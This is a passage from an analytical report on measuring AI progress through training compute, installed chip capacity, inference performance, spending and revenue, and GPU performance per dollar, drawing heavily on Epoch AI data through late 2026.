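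GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 or Grok 4 but is the most capable of the three as measured by ECI. It scores 150, while GPT-4.5 scores about 138. Grok 4, which used more than twice GPT-4.5's training compute, scores 147.4, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

This was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. At 5× a year, the largest runs would have grown about 56-fold in that time. The models with the most compute were often not the ones with the highest scores, so "frontier model" could refer to either group. The ECI and METR's time horizon also began to rise faster during this period. Someone watching only training compute would have missed the speed-up, or might have concluded that progress at the top was slowing.

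Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that compute was the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. That can still be true over long periods and large differences in compute. A model trained with a thousand times as much compute as another will almost certainly be better, and a company that repeats the same recipe with more compute can expect an improvement. But if two models were made in different ways, we can infer very little from a twofold or even tenfold gap in compute about which is more capable. The same is true of which is more dangerous, insofar as danger depends on capability.

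### What is known about the models of 2026

Very little is publicly known about how much compute went into the newest models. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then over a year old, as the largest known training run. In the same month GPT-6 Astra took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Either OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with less compute than Grok 4, or it used more and outsiders have no reliable figure. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but a year later there is no good way to check.

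In a forum post titled *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) guesses 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a 2026 Anthropic model that is "probably Mythos 5". He bases this on the size of model that current chips could train and serve at a reasonable speed, which he puts at about 1.3 trillion active parameters. By the 6-FLOP rule, the model would have had to process about 170 trillion tokens. In 2025, however, You told *Transformer* that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

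If training compute had grown 4× to 5× a year since GPT-3, the largest run would use between 2.6×10^27 and 1.1×10^28 operations in December 2026. The largest known run is 5 to 20 times smaller than that, and even Nesov's guess is only half of the lower figure. The largest runs may have fallen behind the trend, or companies may have kept up with it in secret, and the record doesn't show which.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still gave a growth rate of 5× a year for training compute, and a ten-thousandfold increase since 2020. At 5× a year, an increase that large takes only 5.7 years, so growth from January 2020 would reach it in September 2025. The 5× figure is probably best read as describing 2020 to 2025.

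### No ceiling, but limits

Training compute has no built-in maximum, but every run takes time, chips, electricity and money, and a shortage of any of them can make the growth in compute level off.

The limit on time is the least obvious. Epoch AI argues that it makes no economic sense to train for longer than about nine months. Suppose a company wants a finished model by a certain date. If it starts earlier, it gets more months of computation, but it commits itself to the algorithms and chips of the day it starts, and both are improving quickly. Let the two together improve by a factor g each year. A run of T years that ends on the chosen date then has a value proportional to

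T / g^T,

which is highest when T = 1/ln g. Epoch AI's central estimates are 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware per dollar, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 1/ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's median, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. By this formula, a company that trained for 18 months would end up 30% behind a rival that started ten months later and finished on the same day.

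The best length for a training run depends on how fast algorithms improve. It would be about 12 months if they improved by 2× a year, and less than six months at 6× a year. If AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, it would make sense to shorten training runs, which would hold training compute down just as capabilities were rising faster.

Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit on their length in about May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers compensated by adding chips faster, either by building larger data centres or by spreading one run over several. Developers can also connect new chips in the middle of a run, so growing budgets give them no reason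 to delay a run, and Epoch AI leaves budget growth out of this calculation.

Money and electricity also limit the growth of training compute. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the cost of the largest training cluster would rise about threefold a year to $200 billion in 2030, after which power and chip supply would slow the growth in spending to 20% a year. If hardware kept improving by 1.35× a year and training runs got no longer, compute would then grow by about 1.6× a year and take 17 months to double. In a more pessimistic scenario, spending stops growing at $30 billion because progress is disappointing. Compute would then grow only through better hardware and take more than two years to double.

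Electricity use follows from the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need 138 megawatts if they were H100s. A run 100 times larger, on the same type of chip and over the same 100 days, would need 13.8 gigawatts, nearly half the 29.6-gigawatt capacity that Stanford HAI gives for all AI data centres. More efficient chips will reduce the figure, but at 5× a year training compute grows 100-fold in less than three years, and chip efficiency improves much more slowly.

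Training data may run short as well. Nesov expects that from 2027 developers will not have enough text and will train on the same text several times. He projects that the largest training run will grow from 1.3×10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2×10^28 in 2028 and 2.2×10^29 in 2031. That is a little under 4× a year until 2028 and about 2.2× a year from then to 2031.

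## Total computing capacity and company spending on it

Researchers can estimate how much computing power exists, where it is and what companies pay for it, even when they can't find out how many operations went into a particular model. This is possible because chips are much harder to hide than training runs. Chipmakers report their sales to shareholders, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes a database of chip sales built from financial reports and company disclosures. Epoch AI also tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, since a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power needs permits and is visible from space.

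These totals include experiments and inference, which no list of training runs covers. Outsiders can also see new capacity coming well before anyone uses it, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

### From chip sales to H100-equivalents

Researchers add up different chips by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips shipped rose 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because Broadcom was shipping more of the powerful models.

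Sometimes a company's computing capacity can only be estimated from its electricity capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling needs about 1,376 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.4 million of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a higher estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, because most of OpenAI's computing power by then came from newer chips that do more operations per watt. OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that each year's additions resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time.

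Spending gives a rough check on estimates of computing capacity. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If it had an average of one million H100-equivalents over the year, it paid $1.83 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is a plausible rental price.

Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but some of those chips had not yet been installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

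The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off the AI boom, it grew about 6× a year. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The total stock of computing power tripled in 2025, growing faster than sales because it had been so small before the boom. If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

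The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. About 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 is in the United States, and about 10% is in China.

These series are much shorter than the training-compute record, which goes back to 2010 and earlier. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership start in 2022, are weaker before 2023 and leave out some manufacturers.

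### Who uses the chips

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta have the best models, but together they probably had less than half of the world's running total of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of that total, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30%.

The estimates for Google and Meta are the weakest, because both companies also use AI chips for other things, such as choosing what to show people on Instagram, and Google rents many out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so it may have had more than OpenAI or far less. Who owns the chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1.

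A rise in the world's total computing capacity doesn't translate directly into more computing power for the best models, because the leading companies' share of it can change. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total and keep growing at 4× a year while the total grows at 3×, their share will increase by a third each year, reaching 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. After that, they would have little room to grow faster than the total, so it would become a much better guide to their computing capacity.

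### Compute budgets and final training runs

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's computing spending at 3× a year.

Only a small part of such a budget goes into the training runs that produce named models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to reveal their research spending when they went public in January 2026. They took each Chinese company's reported spending on research computing and compared it with the cost of training the models it released one quarter later. To get that cost from an estimate of FLOP, they used

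cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million on the assumed chips. This estimate is based on a utilisation of 15–35%, the range assumed for most training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
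| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the training cost and could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, either between runs or while someone fixes a bug. If OpenAI's other research used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, those runs would account for about 18% of the operations, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

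Measuring only final training runs leaves out most of the computing used to improve models. A company could double its experiments, find a better method and release a much stronger model without making its largest training run any bigger. Total research computing would include the extra experiments, but it wouldn't show whether they had led to a better model.

The split also affects what a rival has to pay. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns from the leaders what works can skip many of the failed experiments, so they would expect followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. But if followers do save this way, the leaders' budgets are a poor guide to how much money it takes to reproduce a dangerous capability.

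### The Inference Performance Index

H100-equivalents are based on peak FLOP/s, which is often the wrong measure for running a model. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) divides inference into two stages. The chip processes the user's prompt during "prefill", then generates the answer one token at a time during "decode". It has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every decoding step.

Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks* reports that an H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, or one operation per byte. When the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle almost all the time while it reads the weights. For a model with 30 billion parameters,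 reading the weights takes 18 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds.

Serving many users at once reduces how often the chip must read the weights per user, because it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But every conversation also needs some memory of its own, and an AI agent that has been working for hours on a large program needs a lot. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the speed of the links between chips matters too.

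Nvidia's H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same FLOP/s, so comparing the two chips in effect isolates the contribution of memory. They count equally in H100-equivalents, but Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 serves a 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.9 times as fast.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index on 9 November. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. To calculate it, Epoch AI models how much of a fixed workload each type of chip can handle and expresses the result in equivalents of Nvidia's newer GB300 (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix*, 2026).

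The workload has to be fixed because one machine can have very different capacities. The number of tokens it produces per second equals the number of requests it handles at once times the speed each user gets:

throughput = simultaneous requests × tokens per second per request.

In a test published in November 2026, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced about 49,000 tokens a second across 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each user got only 32 tokens a second and often waited seconds for the first one. With five simultaneous requests, each user got 161 tokens a second and the total was 804. A buyer who wants quick answers would rate this machine very differently from one who wants cheap overnight processing.

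Li estimates that one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running agents, though it is only 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit FLOP/s. Nvidia also sells nearly the same silicon in groups of eight chips instead of 72. The groups of 72 handle about 1.9 times as much work per chip, and that difference must come from the links between chips.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6× while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The average unit of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

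The factor of 25 comes from a model of how chips behave, so it's worth comparing with measurements. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can support per megawatt at a required speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system supports up to 20 times as many as the generation that includes the H100. This is NVIDIA's own best figure, and it compares performance per megawatt rather than per chip, but it is far above 2.5.

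The H100-equivalent is based on peak speed, which is becoming a worse measure of how well chips do their work as companies buy more of them to run agents. Any physical unit could become less informative in this way, even if its definition stays exact. Peak speed remains a better guide to training, which processes large amounts of text together, but it is imperfect there too. Denain and Wu assumed a lower utilisation than usual for the Chinese companies because their H800 chips have the H100's peak speed but worse memory and links.

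The new index is more relevant but somewhat less stable. A chip with twice the index value can handle twice as much of the chosen workload, so ratios are meaningful, as they are for FLOP/s. But with a different workload, the 25 could become 10 or 40. Agents will work differently in ten years, and the index will need a new workload. Anyone who wants a lasting record should also keep the number of each chip sold and its memory, bandwidth and speed, so that others can recalculate the old values.

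Software matters as well, and chip sales don't measure its effect. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which the same eight-chip machine produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour when it could store earlier context in a shared pool instead of recomputing it.

The number of agents that could run at once is also easier to relate to risk than peak speed is, because it indicates roughly how much work, or how many cyberattacks, AI systems could carry out simultaneously. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open-weight ones. These estimates do not measure how capable each agent is.

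### Money as a measure

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis calls economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary. Their appeal is that people already understand what money is worth. Most people have some idea of what $40 billion a year could otherwise buy, but few know what 1.5 million H100-equivalents can do. After adjusting for inflation, spending twice as much means giving up twice as much of other things.

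Revenue is better evidence of AI progress than spending on chips, because it comes from customers who have used the product and decided that it was worth the price. Spending on chips reflects what managers and investors expect, and they may be wrong. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is hard to explain unless its models had become more useful to many people.

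Spending on computing capacity is vulnerable to bubbles. The big cloud companies' capital spending was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Linford (2026), in *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*, reports that Amazon alone spent over $77 billion in a quarter, more than twice its cash flow. If investors lost confidence, spending could halve within a year even though the models and chips were as good as before. Total computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, would keep rising, but more slowly.

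Revenue is a fair lower limit on what customers get out of a product, even when the company subsidizes it. If a company charges $1 for an answer that costs it $3 to produce, the customer still thinks the answer is worth at least $1. But we can't infer the answer's value from its $3 cost, or tell how many answers people would buy at full price. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $17 billion and its net loss as $23.29 billion. A loss that large shows that investors are covering a great deal of spending, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic sells below cost, because the spending includes research on future models.

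Circular financing is a more serious problem because it makes revenue less reliable as a measure too. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion although no outside customer has paid for anything. Real arrangements are less blatant, but Linford reports that Nvidia discussed guaranteeing a customer's loans, and Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which are also its competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest AI developers plan to deploy far more infrastructure than their profits could pay for, so they depend on outside funding. These deals don't distort a count of chips, because the chips are real.

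Spending figures also vary in what they count. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That would last 22 years at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, but two and a half years if its spending keeps quadrupling every year. Some capital spending buys no computing power yet. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), part of the nearly $700 billion expected from the largest cloud companies in 2026 goes towards future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems. Prices also affect how much computing power a given sum buys. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, so a company could have spent 30% more without getting any more computing power.

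How fast AI seems to be growing depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The biggest cloud companies' capital spending has been rising by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. Multiplying the two (1.7 × 1.49) gives 2.5×, which is the growth in computing power sold. Measured by the number of agents it could run, capacity grew 4.6×. These figures describe the same build-out, though they don't cover exactly the same chips or months.

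Spending also has an upper limit, unlike the number of computing operations. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it grew 70% a year, it would equal the world's present output in under nine years. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Epoch AI likewise considers it natural to expect the leading companies' revenue growth to fall from 3× a year to 2×, and then to 50% or less, as they approach the size of the largest firms. Spending must therefore level off at some point, which won't by itself mean that AI has stopped improving.

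## Computing performance per dollar

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) traces the cost of computation from 1850, about a century before AI research began, to 2006. Clerks added up ledgers by hand at the start of that period, and people used personal computers by the end. Adjusted for inflation, computation became about seven trillion times cheaper.

### Clerks, calculators and computers

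Nordhaus measures computing speed relative to a person with pencil and paper who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine could do nine minutes' work in a minute and a half, which is six times as fast. Early speeds depended on the operator as well as the device. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best calculator operator in Japan. The champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone with a pencil, while a person with the lowest Japanese abacus licence was about 10% faster than someone with a pencil.

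Nobody rates a modern computer by how fast it adds up a ledger, and an adding machine can't play chess, so no single test covers the whole period. Nordhaus joined several. He compared machines by addition time until about 1944, then by formulas and by instructions per second, and from the 1990s by SPEC scores, which show how fast a computer runs a set of real programs. One formula, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, needs so few facts about a machine that it works for a clerk as well as a mainframe:

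power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8).

The first part estimates how much information one operation handles. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. If a machine couldn't multiply, Nordhaus assumed that it added repeatedly. For later computers, a reference machine links the results of one test to those of the next. The VAX-11/780, for example, counts as one million instructions per second and is about 150 million times as fast as a clerk, so a computer rated 1,000 times as fast as the VAX is about 150 billion times as fast as a clerk.

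The Epoch Capabilities Index links its benchmarks in a similar way, through models tested on several of them. But Nordhaus could check his chain from end to end, because a modern computer can do the same arithmetic as a clerk. A Dell computer did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as the clerk, compared with 410 billion times by the chain. AI models can also be tested on old benchmarks, but the best models all score close to 100%, so the scores barely separate them, whereas a faster computer still finishes the arithmetic sooner.

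The chain is less reliable over short periods. In two tests of the same 30 personal computers in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar grew 24% a year in one and 38% in the other, and Nordhaus never found out why they differed. Estimates for the earliest machines differ by up to a factor of three. That is tiny compared with a factor of seven trillion, but large enough to hide the slow progress before 1945, when the yearly fall in price was too small to distinguish from zero.

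After 1945, the price of a given amount of computing halved every year and a half to two years. It halved every 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985, then every 11 months in the following decade. The rate of improvement can therefore hold for a decade and then change threefold in the next.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record for general-purpose processors to 2022. They linked different versions of the SPEC benchmark using machines tested on more than one version. They found that the price of computation was still falling fast, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. AI mostly runs on other chips, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs), which have separate series.

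### Why the modern series disagree

In a 2022 analysis for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. In Epoch AI's 2026 series, performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found a different rate for each number format and much slower growth for memory.

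| Source | Chips | Measured per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 33% | 2.5 years |
| same | 26 GPUs used in AI research | 32-bit speed | 40% | 2.1 years |
| same | 57 best-value GPUs of their month | 32-bit speed | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 41% | 2.0 years |
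| same | same | 32-bit speed | 31% | 2.5 years |
| same | same | memory capacity | 9% | 8 years |
| same | same | memory bandwidth | 8% | 9 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, by spending, 2023–2025 | speed adjusted for number length | 49% | 1.7 years |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of chips. The 2022 analysis gave every model of GPU equal weight, so a gaming card that few people bought counted as much as a chip that filled data centres. The GPUs used in AI research improved faster, but the sample included only 26 of them, so their doubling time could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that AI researchers had moved to better GPUs over time, which would make the hardware appear to improve faster than it did.

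Number formats explain much of the rest. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their 32-bit speed for those years. Their 16-bit trend therefore includes a large one-time gain from switching to shorter numbers and another from "tensor cores", circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Their 32-bit figure of 31% is close to the 33% in the 2022 analysis, although the two studies covered very different chips. Data-centre chips gained speed faster than other GPUs, but their prices also rose by about 15% a year.

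Adjusting for inflation makes less difference. Epoch AI's figure of 49% would be 45% without the adjustment. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices, so their rates would be a few percentage points higher in constant dollars.

These estimates may not conflict. Epoch AI's series covers only 12 quarters, and the 90% interval for its 49% estimate is 36% to 66%, which includes the 41% estimate for 16-bit speed.

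### Performance sold, divided by money spent

Epoch AI's newer series doesn't average over models of chip. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold),

where the sums run over all the chips in the data, so the chips people spend most on count most. In the last quarter of 2025 buyers spent $32.0 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and $15.5 billion on the GB200, which gave 1.76 times as much. With the other chips included, $60.1 billion bought performance that would have cost $139.8 billion in H100s, so the average was 2.3. At the start of 2023 it was 0.9.

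Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went on the H100 generation, and then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to its successor, Blackwell. A forecast based on the first half of the series would have badly underestimated 2025, and one based on the second half could be just as wrong about 2027. The 49% figure is the slope of a line fitted to all 12 quarters. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is 40% a year.

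### Counting bits as well as operations

Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a series that mixes number formats can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old chip does 100 trillion 32-bit operations a second and a new one does 400 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The series would show a fourfold improvement, although both chips process the same number of bits per second.

Epoch AI avoids this by using total processing performance, a unit from US export controls that multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by how many bits each number has. Both chips in the example are rated at 3,200 trillion bit-operations a second.

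Nvidia has presented a thousandfold gain in chip speed over eight years, but the gain is about 130-fold after adjusting for the size of the numbers and for skipped calculations. The company compared the 19 trillion operations a second of its 2016 P100 with the 20,000 trillion of its 2024 B200. The P100's operations used 16-bit numbers and the B200's used 4-bit ones, and the B200 reaches that speed only when it can skip calculations with zeros. Without skipping, it does 10,000 trillion operations a second. Multiplying operations by the bits in each number gives 40,000 trillion bit-operations a second for the B200 and 304 trillion for the P100.

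In Epoch AI's comparison, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI's unrounded figures give about 37 times as much performance per dollar, an increase of 49% a year over nine years.

The adjustment is imperfect. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, which leaves its bit-operations unchanged. But Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, which uses nearly the same silicon as the GB300, at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations and 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations, about three times as many. That comes to 36,000 or 56,000 trillion bit-operations, 118 or 184 times the P100's figure. Epoch AI's figure of "roughly 200" therefore appears to be based on the 4-bit speed. A buyer whose work needs 8-bit numbers would get only about 21 times the P100's performance per dollar, which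 is 41% growth a year.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout. This makes old and new chips comparable, but it leaves out the shorter formats that chipmakers have concentrated on. The choice of format can change which chip is faster. In 2025 AMD's best chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic but one-seventh as fast in 32-bit.

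Chipmakers also have little room left to shorten number formats. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave one bit per number.

### Peak speeds and uncertain prices

All of these GPU series use the peak speeds on specification sheets. Nvidia quotes these speeds for a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly before overheating. The bigger problem is that chips often sit idle while they wait for data from memory. At the rates in the table, the 16-bit arithmetic that a dollar buys grows 31-fold in ten years, while the memory bandwidth it buys only doubles. Work limited by memory therefore gets cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic does. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for memory limits, but only since about 2025 and for one kind of workload.

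The prices are less certain than the speeds. Nvidia usually doesn't publish official prices for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their chips out of the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find a price. Epoch AI estimates one typical price per chip and keeps it fixed, except for the H100, which it puts at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. That price cut, together with inflation, raised the H100's performance per dollar by 25% although the chip stayed the same.

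Performance per dollar in this series can improve through better engineering or because a seller accepts a smaller profit. Nvidia's prices include a large margin. Google and Amazon design their own chips and mostly use them in their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300, though an outside customer would probably have to pay much more for the TPU. If Google and Amazon made more of their own chips and bought fewer from Nvidia, the average would rise even if no chip had improved. The effect is still small, because the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, though they supplied 11% of the performance.

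US export rules have lowered average performance per dollar. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them, and the chip provided about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025, enough to lower that quarter's average by about 9%.

### Did scarcity reverse the trend in 2026?

Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, just as computing was getting more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that by September the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28, up 22% in a month. These are different kinds of price, so they don't form one series, and the differences are large even within a single month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge,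 With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median of $3.53 for advertised H100 prices in mid-October, 29% above what customers were paying. Amazon's list price that month was $6.88, according to IntuitionLabs.

Providers may also advertise prices when they have nothing left to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out.

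The rise in rents over the year is clearer. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), in the newspaper 星島日報, reports that the H100's rent rose nearly 60% in the year to late November, so a dollar rented about 37% less of the same chip than a year earlier. Newer chips offer better value, but probably not enough to make up for this. In September the B200 cost about twice as much to rent as the H100 on Ornn and does about 2.5 times as many bit-operations, so it gave about 23% more per dollar. Someone who switched from the H100 to the B200 during the year would still have ended up with roughly a quarter less peak performance per dollar. This estimate combines two sources and two dates, and the result could differ for a job that depends on memory.

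Memory prices were part of the cause. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) puts the price increases for DRAM, the working memory of computers, at about 80%, 40% and 20% in the second, third and fourth quarters of 2026, which together roughly triple the price. SemiAnalysis found that manufacturers raised server prices by more than the added cost of memory, and that some operators delayed or cancelled data centres as a result, which made chips harder to rent. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending that year.

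Epoch AI's method would pick up only part of this increase, because it counts the price of the chip and its attached memory but not the rest of the server. The attached memory is expensive too. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the newest type in 2027. At those prices, 288 gigabytes, the amount on AMD's best chip of 2025, would cost $6,900 to $12,700, compared with about $26,000 for a whole H100 in 2025.

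The shortage may be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. Rental prices were mixed, with the two newest chips moving in opposite directions in a single week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Memory will probably stay expensive for longer. TrendForce expects DRAM prices not to level off until the second half of 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

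The trend probably reversed in 2026 for people who rent chips, but nobody has yet published the sales and price data needed to tell whether it also reversed for people who buy them. In a long record this would be a modest setback, because a 60% rise in price cancels about 14 months of growth at 49% a year. The chips are as fast as before, so their performance per dollar will recover if prices fall.

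### Who can afford a given computation

This series is relevant to risk because it shows how quickly a computation that only a few companies can afford becomes affordable to many others. At 49% growth a year, a computation that costs $100 million would cost $1 million after about 11.5 years. At 31%, the rate for 32-bit speed, it would take 17 years, so the choice of series makes a big difference to anyone planning for wider access.

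Scarcity can also delay improvements in computing performance per dollar. Repeating GPT-4's training run would take roughly 17 million chip-hours on H100s running at 35% of their peak speed. At the one-year rental prices above, the run would have cost $29 million in October 2025 and $40 million five months later.

The relevant price is the one the buyer would have to pay. Google's cost for its own chips is a poor guide to what a small company or a criminal group could afford, so for them a market price that includes Nvidia's margin, or a rental price, is a better measure than a procurement cost. The price also depends on the country. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 gave 5.2 times as much performance per dollar as the best chip Nvidia could sell to China under the 2025 rules. The gap fell to 2.6 times when the US government approved sales of the H200. Even a buyer with enough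 money may find that every provider has sold out.

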